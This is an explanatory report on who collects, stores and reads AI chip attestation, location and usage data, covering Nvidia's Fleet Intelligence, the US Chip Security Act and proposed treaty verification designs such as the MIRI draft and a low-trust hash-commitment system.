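# Who Keeps and Who Reads the Compliance Data That AI Chips Report

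## What would AI chips report, and why does it matter who keeps the reports?

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, and the biggest projects connect thousands of them in data centres for months at a time. If states ever agreed to limit AI development, chips would be an obvious thing to monitor. Software can be copied freely, but each chip has to be made, shipped, installed and powered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, estimates in *Verification of Frontier AI* that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips. The chips could also help with monitoring by reporting where they are, how heavily they are used and whether their hardware and firmware are genuine.

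An international inspectorate, which checks whether parties to an agreement comply with it, would want those reports, but none exists for AI. The UN brief mentions a "designated international body" only as one possible recipient of notices from AI developers, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats international AI agreements as something for the future. Current work on chip reporting, including Nvidia's own software and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, comes mostly from American efforts to stop smuggling. Under a treaty, inspectors would instead use the same data to detect violations. The data would also interest rival governments that want to know what another country's data centres are doing.

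### Proof that a chip is genuine

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the state of its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The chip signs the statement with a private key, which is a long secret number, and anyone can check the signature mathematically using the matching public key. In practice, nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

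In the exchange that *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes, the verifier first sends the device a nonce, a number used only once. The device measures its own firmware and configuration, signs the measurements and the nonce together, and sends the result back. Without the nonce, a corrupted device could replay a report it made before it was corrupted.

What the verifier does next is easiest to follow on a real chip. Nvidia publishes little about this, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the H100's procedure together by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the hardware. During manufacture each chip receives a unique identity key, burned into fuses on the silicon. At start-up the chip mixes this fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which signs its reports. The verifier then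 goes through these steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the signing key up to a root certificate belonging to Nvidia. It substitutes its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied the chain.
2. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has lost its validity.
3. It requests the report and checks the signature on it.
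4. It compares the measurements in the report (64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of some component) with reference values that it fetches from another Nvidia service. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Passing an attestation check proves that a genuine chip with known firmware has just responded, but not where the chip is or what it is being used for. The check also relies on the manufacturer at nearly every step, so a later section discusses who holds the root key.

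Whether a report identifies the individual chip depends on the design. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes server processors that can sign reports with either of two keys. Both show that the hardware is genuine AMD hardware, but only one reveals which physical chip is running. An inspectorate that wanted to count chips would need reports that identify each chip, so its archive would also be an inventory. A signature shows where a report came from and that nobody has altered it, but keeping outsiders from reading the report also requires encryption.

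### Where the chip is

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating AI chips. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals may not reach the inside of a data centre reliably. IAPS prefers ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's location from the time its signed reply takes to arrive.

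A trusted server at a known place notes the time and sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it and replies. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and come back, so it spent at most 5 milliseconds on each leg. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and 5 × 200 gives 1,000. The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. In general

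distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A radio link through air or space can carry signals faster than fibre, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A verifier who worries about such links has to use that figure, so the same 10-millisecond round trip allows a distance of 1,500 kilometres. No adversary can beat this looser bound, but it makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS guesses that chips quite near a server would often fail to prove they were nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases, because ordinary internet traffic is so much slower than light.

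Whether it is useful to locate a chip to within 1,000 kilometres depends on the geography. Seoul is roughly 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China, so a server in Seoul could rule out Qingdao only if the chip replied within 6 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or 4 milliseconds at vacuum speed. Internet routes are sometimes too slow for this. IAPS gives an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 milliseconds, nearly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far. By the formula, a chip that takes 356 milliseconds to reply could be up to 35,600 kilometres away, and therefore anywhere on Earth. An unsigned proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would have servers repeat the measurement, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest reply, which removes delays caused by temporary congestion but not those caused by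 a roundabout route.

A chip's owner can make the chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying the reply or sending it by a longer route. The owner cannot make it seem nearer, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. Cheating can therefore widen the circle of possible locations but cannot shrink it below the true distance, and a very wide circle is itself suspicious, as Mulligan (2025) notes in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. IAPS suggests that a reply arriving after a set number of milliseconds should not count as proof at all.

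All of this assumes that the private key has stayed inside the chip. Someone who extracts it can have an ordinary computer near the server answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue. An engineer told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the die itself and that extracting it would take highly specialised tools. That may deter a smuggler, but a government that hosts thousands of these chips has the tools and the time to extract the key. IAPS places treaty verification among the cases that call for provably secure hardware or software. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only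 in small-scale tests.

With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and rule out anywhere outside the overlap, which is how *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a claimed location. Some schemes go further and use typical internet speeds to estimate the most probable location, but that estimate is easier to fool. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delay moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An adversary who leases a private fibre line can instead make the chip appear closer than it is. Neither trick breaks the bound set by the speed of light. The verifier must still choose a cut-off that its slowest honest chip can meet, and *5G CATS* (2026) estimates that each millisecond of slack gives an adversary about 100 kilometres of room to hide a chip.

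A ping gives away very little, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who told Mulligan that it would reveal nothing about the customer's work and "not even where exactly the chip is". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to reveal even less, in which the device measures its own distance from the server and reports only that it is in an allowable area. This is fair for a single chip on a single day, but an archive of pings from every enrolled chip over several years would reveal more. IAPS thinks that picking out one large cluster would take a precision of a few kilometres, which most pings lack, but counting chips by region and tracking how the count grows need much less precision. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets.

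### What the chip is doing

A genuine chip in a permitted place may still be training a forbidden model. To find out, an inspectorate would need usage data: the chips' power draw, their utilisation (the share of their capacity at work) and samples of the traffic between them. The chips themselves could report some of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes separate devices attached to the chips, such as power sensors and network taps.

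One use of the data is to check how much of a data centre's computing time is accounted for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator declares jobs that account for 7 million, and inspectors can confirm them, the inspectors then need to work out whether a prohibited training run would fit into the remaining 200,000. This check requires an unbroken record, since every missing day adds 240,000 chip-hours that nobody can verify.

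Power readings alone are weak evidence of what a chip computes. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could make different kinds of work hard to tell apart by power consumption, although inspectors would do better if they had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind looks like. Network traffic is much stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues envisage taps that intercept what chips send one another and compare it with the work that the operator declared. But this traffic may include pieces of the model, the training data and the code, which a company or a state most wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues therefore insist on devices that both sides have vetted and on analysis that keeps the contents confidential.

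Much of this equipment either does not exist yet or is untested against a serious opponent. The experts behind the UN brief disagreed about whether hardware-based verification between states is feasible at all. Some thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it would never be possible.

### Four powers and five abuses

Control over the data involves four powers, which different bodies could hold. The first is collection, which means running the servers and sensors and deciding when to ping the chips. The second is custody, which means storing the data and having the power to copy, withhold or delete them. The third is access, which means being allowed to read the data. The fourth is deciding whether the data show a breach.

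Engineers already separate some of these roles. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document from the body that develops internet standards, distinguishes the device that produces evidence, the verifier that appraises it, and the "relying party" that acts on the result. One organisation can fill several of these roles, or several organisations can share one. The scheme has no separate role for keeping records, though several of the roles may keep copies as a secondary task. This is reasonable when a bank wants to know whether the system it is dealing with is safe right now, but in a treaty dispute the decisive record may be two years old.

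Different bodies can hold these powers in practice too. In the plan that Avellar and Grunewald sketch for US export controls, chip manufacturers would run the servers and record the results, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, would request the checks and follow up suspicious results. An inspectorate in the Bureau's place would be judging evidence that it had neither gathered nor kept.

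A custodian acting in bad faith could forge data. Signatures help, because any change to a report that a chip has signed makes the signature check fail. The timing is still vulnerable, because the server measures the delay and whoever controls the server can record 4 milliseconds when the reply took 40. IAPS cites work in which controlling a third of the servers was enough to shift a chip's estimated location by about 700 kilometres.

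A custodian needs no such skill to withhold reports. It can pass on the harmless months and blame the gaps on the network, and the inspectorate cannot tell whether the chip stopped reporting or the custodian held the reports back. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, which is sensible, but an honest owner would then take the blame for what the custodian did. Deleting reports does harm later, because a change in a chip's usual reply time is one sign that somebody has moved it, and nobody can detect that change without the earlier times.

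An intelligence service or a competitor could spy by copying the archive, which would leave every record in place and every signature valid. The state whose data centres the records describe might never find out. Baker and colleagues warn of this sort of harm, writing that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise both information and power.

A custodian could also warn a violator, as could anyone else who can see a suspicious reading or just which records the inspectorate has asked for. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that shows how violators might use the time a warning gives them. Prosecutors allege that three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that inspectors were shown non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers after the real machines had left.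 One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the visit.

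## Who holds location and usage data from AI chips today?

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already runs a service that gathers usage, attestation and location data from its customers' data centres. In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to vote on a defence bill that would let the Commerce Department keep its own register of where exported AI chips are and who uses them. A new inspectorate would have to get its data from Nvidia or the Commerce Department, or build a separate system.

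### From the server to Nvidia's cloud

Nvidia offers its Fleet Intelligence service free as a maintenance tool. Operators with thousands of GPUs want to know which ones are overheating, failing or idle. Much of the information a repair team wants would also interest an inspector.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia enrols a server. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an administrator logs in to Nvidia's website and creates an enrolment token, a code that expires after a chosen period. The administrator then installs a small program called the agent on the server and runs a command containing the token. Within about five minutes, the server appears in the company's list of machines.

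From then on, according to Nvidia, the agent collects readings of the GPUs' power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory use, and of the server's processor, disk and network activity. The source code is public, so the Malaysian company or anyone else can check what the agent collects. In its launch post of May 2026, Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change the server's settings, and says it gathers only data about the machines and their condition. Such readings could show that a chip had worked at full power for six weeks, but not which model it was training.

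The agent streams the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service looks for errors, compares them with the machine's history and recommends repairs. It must read the data to do this, so Nvidia would see the readings even if encryption in transit hid them from outsiders.

Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also checks attestations. The agent collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. At the May launch, this worked only on Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence could monitor the H100, which is from the older Hopper generation, but could not check its attestations. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, a later version added even older chips, such as the A100. A fleet-wide total therefore includes both chips whose identity has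 been verified and chips that the owner's server has only listed.

The launch post mentions chip signatures only for attestation. Someone who controls the server and rewrites the agent might therefore be able to report a busy chip as idle. A state hiding a training run has a strong reason to do this, whereas a commercial customer has little reason to falsify its own maintenance dashboard.

Location is the least documented part. In the early version, the customer created "compute zones", groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country, and assigned each machine to a zone by hand. The agent later took over this task, and the records now have a location field. The release notes do not explain how the agent determines a machine's location. If it reads a label that the owner typed into a settings file, the location is only the owner's claim, whereas a ping would set a physical bound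 on where the machine could be. An inspector would need to know which method the agent uses.

### What the customer, Nvidia and US auditors can see

Customers see everything the agent sends from their machines. They can view it on a dashboard, and since version 1.6 their software can also download it. When one company owns the machines and another rents them, the service can show alerts to both, but each sets up its own notifications and cannot see the other's.

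Nvidia can see every customer's data because all of them send their readings to its platform. It also gathers anonymous data on faults across all installations to predict failures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that if Nvidia found some of its chips in China this way, it could not switch them off but could probably work out how they got there.

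Nvidia stores the data and can copy them, but the customer largely decides when they are deleted. Nvidia's *Settings* page for the service gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. That default is too short for a treaty dispute over a two-year-old record. Customers can also have the service remove machines that have been offline for some time, though it logs the removals and keeps the machines in its inventory reports. These options are reasonable for a company that scraps old servers, but under a treaty they would let the party under suspicion decide how long the evidence is kept.

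The US government has no documented login of its own. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits" (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security). A customer could presumably show the auditors an inventory report. Since version 1.5, this report has been available as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate. The signature rules out later edits but doesn't prove that the customer's server sent true data.

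TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says that Nvidia itself verifies the chips during BIS inspections, whereas Nvidia says its customers do this. The difference matters to anyone worried about spying, because a customer who hands over a report knows what the auditors received but might never learn of data Nvidia sent directly to BIS.

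### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as a service that customers could choose to install. It said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into a chip). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

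The company said the service then covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and was still growing. That number is fairly small for Nvidia, which said in May that it operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. The total is hard to interpret without a breakdown by country or customer type. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a government ministry or a car maker with its own data centre could presumably still decline.

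TechRadar points out that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify locations. Nvidia also announced no minimum retention period. Without these details, the requirement is closer to a promise than to a monitoring system. Nvidia does say that it will keep checking equipment at customers' sites after delivery.

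The announcement followed a new US rule, which BIS issued in November to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS believes "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid, and Nvidia says it is implementing the remote-access rules worldwide.

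Location data are of little use against evasion through remote rental. A server can be in the Malaysian building specified in its licence while a company in China rents it over the internet. To detect this, an auditor needs to know who is renting the server, and the cloud company's contracts and payment records are a better source for that than its chips.

The rule also gives cloud companies a reason to accept monitoring. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with an Asian hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new rules were another hurdle for honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region", but that his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped those customers get approval. According to Martin, BIS has not made the software a condition for a licence, but if Rudometkin is typical, exporters will offer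 the data in the hope that it helps them get one.

Nvidia has a conflict of interest as a custodian of this data, because it could lose sales by finding smuggled chips in its own records. A 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website questions whether the company's board exercises meaningful oversight of export compliance. It contrasts recent indictments with the statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The letter also cites a claim by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the 2026 financial year, partly through illegal diversion. Culper is a short-seller, which profits when a share price falls, so its claim needs independent support, but Nvidia has a conflict of interest even if the claim is wrong.

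A foreign government might worry more about Nvidia's closeness to Washington. On 30 November the company also announced a "global intelligence" team, with staff who had previously worked in government, to engage with the US intelligence and national security community. Malaysia would have no way to check whether this team ever accesses Fleet Intelligence data.

### The Commerce Department's own record

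The *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the US government a register that does not depend on Nvidia's voluntary cooperation. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga led a matching bill in the House. Within 180 days, Cotton's version would require every advanced AI chip to have a way to verify its location before it could leave the country.

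Huizenga's later text, which he offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, is looser about the method and broader about the data. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and have final ones in force within a year. Exported chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Pings from a trusted server would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits or a company's periodic declaration that all its chips are accounted for. (The amendment calls these declarations attestations, though no chip signs them.)

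Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it might demand pings from a Malaysian neocloud but accept a declaration from an American company with a data centre nearby. A company headquartered in the United States could make such declarations if Commerce was satisfied that it kept secure control of the chips. A foreign company would also need Commerce to find it reliable.

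Whatever the mechanism, the department could "maintain a record" of each covered chip's location and current end-user, and could compel companies to supply the information. Cotton's bill placed that duty only on holders of an export licence or other authorisation. Huizenga's text extends it to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. That includes Nvidia and could include a security firm guarding the building where the chip is kept.

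The record would be an inventory of chips, not a log of their activity. The amendment does not mention utilisation or power readings, and it drops Cotton's instruction to study "workload verification", meaning ways to check what chips are computing. It also does not define "end-user", so the entry for a rented chip might name either the cloud company or its tenant. Detailed usage data would stay with Nvidia and its customers unless Commerce found another legal way to obtain it.

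The scheme would exclude chips inside the United States. That makes sense for an export-control law, which is concerned with chips that leave the country. But the scheme would not work as the basis for a treaty, because the other parties would have no American entries to check.

The amendment also sets no date for deleting entries and gives foreign governments no right to read or correct them. It acknowledges that some countries have data localisation laws, which require certain data to stay within their borders. Commerce would have to propose how its rules could apply in those countries, with "flexibility" where local law calls for a new approach. For example, the data might stay on a server in the host state, with only answers to specific questions leaving the server. But Commerce would decide, and the amendment does not require the host state's consent.

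As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law but had not been enacted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package, after leaders in both chambers had agreed. People familiar with the talks told her that it had undergone "minimal changes". Negotiators had not yet released the package, so the details of the June text might still change. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so including the Act in this one gives it a good chance of passing.

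### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own people told him tracking was feasible. Their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's people put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

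Foster has a bill to pass, so his recollection alone should not settle the matter, but other evidence supports him. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that ping-based verification worked in a demonstration on H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers. It also cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that the world would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little in this industry. The method has not been tested against a government that is trying to defeat it.

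*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes the opposite objection, that the bill demands too little. It points out that on-site audits need only be periodic, so an operator who knows the date could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman admits having no legal background, but the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that the worry is sound. If Commerce relied mainly on such audits, its records would contain only what companies chose to show auditors that day.

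In 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, warned that attackers who found a flaw in a chip's tracking mechanism could locate sensitive systems or even shut them down. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, a researcher at AT&T found a design flaw in that access. The group also feared that concerns about data sovereignty would lead foreign buyers to turn to Chinese suppliers.

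Supporters reply that pings need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, since the chip already contains the signing key. Some of the group's fears also concerned parts of Cotton's bill that Huizenga's text leaves out, such as a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. The newer text adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location verification. That should reassure chip makers somewhat, though a foreign government might notice that the clause does not forbid Commerce to require a kill switch.

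The reply about pings also does not address the register, which would list every exported AI chip with its location and end-user. That list would be well worth stealing. Since it would not include chips that stay in the United States, a leak would mostly harm the countries and companies that had bought chips from the United States.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Transformer links Chinese worries about Nvidia's chips to the tracking bill, which was then two months old. Nvidia denied the charge in general terms. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors",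 since hackers would exploit them.

Nvidia can collect location data and still be right that its chips have no backdoor. Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor, because customers install it knowingly and can read its code, and the later requirement for neoclouds is no evidence that the H20 had one. But a government may also object to open reporting. Sixteen months after Nvidia told China that the chips had no hidden channel to the United States, it was requiring some foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which sends data there openly.

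### What a third country gets

Malaysia hosts data centres full of these chips, though it designs none of them and has no defence treaty with the United States. It benefits in some ways from the current arrangement. Its cloud companies may get licences more easily if they accept monitoring, and they can read all the data from their own machines. If the United States accused one of them of losing 2,000 chips, the company could produce its logs and an inventory report signed by Nvidia, as long as it had kept them.

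The Malaysian government receives none of this data directly. It cannot see what Nvidia holds about machines in Malaysia, or find out which American agencies have seen it. If the company in this example had deleted its logs, or had sold the chips itself, Malaysia would have to rely on what Nvidia or the Commerce Department told it. It also could not use either one's records to check on its neighbours, on the United States, or on China, whose domestic chips report to neither.

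A treaty that relied on the American record would also lose its evidence if the US ended the monitoring. Under the House amendment, Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to notify Congress 30 days in advance, but not the states where the chips are located. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense as a policy only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this "may not exist for much longer".

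Malaysia could still pass its own law requiring every data centre to give a national authority a copy of the Fleet Intelligence agent's readings, which the agent can write to local files as well as send to Nvidia. The government would then hold an archive that no foreign company could withhold or delete. But the archive would cover only Malaysia, and other countries would have to trust the Malaysian government not to alter it.

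## What do proposals for an AI treaty say about who should receive the data?

A treaty could have someone other than the host state keep the records, or let inspectors check them without taking them away. Researchers have worked out several designs, which differ on where the records are created, who stores them, who can read them and what leaves the data centre.

### What a treaty body would receive

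Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) provide the fullest legal text, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want states to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. They admit the political will for this does not exist today and offer their draft articles as an example for negotiators to revise.

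The MIRI draft would create an Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which would set the technical rules and coordinate the monitoring. The Technical Body is the closest thing in the draft to an inspectorate, but it would not be very independent, because the Council would appoint its director-general and could recall them, only Council members would pay into its regular budget, and either country could veto its decisions.

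Most clearly, the technical body would receive a list of chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. It would then send the body a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until the body had certified its destruction.

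A register of this kind is a government's own unsigned declaration, so inspectors would have to visit the site or compare the register with sales records to catch a false entry.

The technical body would also receive plans for large training runs in advance. The draft bans runs of more than 10²⁴ mathematical operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Before a run between the two limits, the state would have to report all the training code and data. The technical body's staff would get supervised access to this material at the training facility or through a secure channel, with logs of who looked at what and protection against copying. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and they could not take away data or storage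 devices.

However, the same article lets the technical body request checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the finished model, and test them at its own facilities. This is odd, because an inspector could not leave with a copy of a log file, and the finished model may well be the most valuable thing in the building.

The draft is vaguer about usage data. States would accept continuous on-site verification of how much their chips are used, by means that might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and reruns of declared work. But no article specifies where the footage and readings would go, who would store them, who would hold the keys or when the data would be deleted. The draft leaves many details to annexes that nobody has written yet. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation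 Treaty similarly left inspection details to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This is a reasonable way to draft a treaty, but it means nobody can cite the MIRI text for or against a central archive of usage data.

Chips that report their own location play only a small part in the plan. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest adding location tracking to firmware updates, perhaps bundled with security patches so that owners have a reason to install the updates. They rate this as somewhat useful for finding clusters of about 16 to 100 H100s. They would not rely on it against a government, which could refuse the update or probably defeat the security of today's chips. On who would receive the location reports, they say only that both domestic authorities and international verifiers could use them.

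### Two governments with a copy of everything

Under Article X of the draft, the technical body would give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from either country.

The technical body would never be the only one to hold the data. If Malaysia filed a register, the body, Washington and Beijing would each have a copy, and the body could not withhold Malaysian data from either government even if it thought one of them was misusing it. The two governments, acting as the Council, would also decide whether Malaysia had broken the rules.

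Scher and colleagues defend this approach as realistic. They expect both powers to insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis, and they want to centralise only the functions that need it. The Cold War agreements on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms similarly made each party responsible for checking the other. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides exchanged almost all the telemetry (the readings a missile sends back in flight) from their missile tests, along with any equipment needed to play it back. A separate classified agreement covered the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms.

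Direct exchange also protects against some abuses by a custodian. Neither government would have to worry that the technical body was withholding data, and if the body lost or deleted an American register, China would still have its copy.

The weakness of this arrangement is that other states, such as Malaysia, would give their secrets to the United States and China but have no general right to see what either had declared. Under START I, by contrast, the two sides exchanged secrets. The Council could invite selected states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, and it would supply "appropriate information" if a state raised a concern about another. In both cases, the Council would decide how much to share. If the United States and China quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations, a third state would have no means of its own to check them.

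The draft offers other states reasons to join. Only parties could own large clusters or count on buying AI chips, and the Council could expand. A small Council would also be able to change the rules faster as the technology changes. These are good reasons for a state to tolerate the arrangement, but they don't give it evidence that the two largest AI powers are complying.

Unfiltered sharing also conflicts with Article XIII, under which no party gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. If a Chinese company gave the technical body a checkpoint it had requested, the body would have received that checkpoint and, on a literal reading of Article X, would have to pass it to the US government. Negotiators could fix this with a short list of exceptions. Until they did, the company would take a large risk by complying.

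### Sending results instead of records

Another approach is to check the data where they are held and release only the result. A precedent from nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system for confirming that an object is a real warhead. The check requires radiation readings, which could reveal how the weapon works. CIVET therefore analyses them with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only a yes or no.

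*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft now in version 0.2, applies this idea to data centres. It assumes that the host state is working with all of its companies to cheat, that the other state wants to steal their models, and that both have the best hackers in the world. Under the proposed system, confidential data would not leave the facility even in encrypted form, because a thief could keep an encrypted copy and read it later if someone stole the key or broke the cipher.

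The system depends on hash commitments. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, the slightest change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the data. The process would go like this:

1. Network taps on the cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips. They compute fingerprints of it without interpreting the contents.
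2. The fingerprints leave the building over an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the host state and the verifier receive the same ones. Both store them. Each side also records the time for itself, because a timestamp from the tap could carry smuggled information in its last digits.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or whatever it would need to reproduce it, with a list of what each stretch contains.
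4. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a checking room inside the data centre, which has no connection to outside networks except a few controlled links.
5. At least three separate sets of computers in the room rerun the work and screen it for violations. The host state trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
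6. If the computers agree, the result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the result might simply be the list of fingerprints checked.

The low-trust system uses three sets of computers because rival states will probably never trust the same chip. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The low-trust system requires both sides to trust only simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters, which they can examine in a laboratory.

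The fingerprints make it much less of a problem that the operator keeps the records used to check its own compliance. If the operator alters a record, the record no longer matches the fingerprint that the verifier already has. If the operator deletes the record, the operator cannot answer the challenge, which counts as a failure. Fleet Intelligence customers, by contrast, can get rid of records by shortening the retention period.

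An honest operator whose disks had burned would also fail the challenge. The draft raises concern about such cases and cites the mistaken confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against reading too much into ambiguous technical signs. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and determine whether error or cheating caused it, but the draft does not provide a procedure for this.

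Random checks can catch a good deal of cheating without anyone examining everything. If a fraction *f* of the records would expose a violation and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records show a violation, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do, the same 300 checks give about a 26% chance, and the verifier needs around 3,000 to get back to 95%. These figures assume that a check always recognises a violation. That is plausible if the violation is running an unapproved model, but less so if it is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because recognising that takes judgement. The low-trust system might use AI inspectors for this, and the verifier could recheck old records with better software if the operator still had them.

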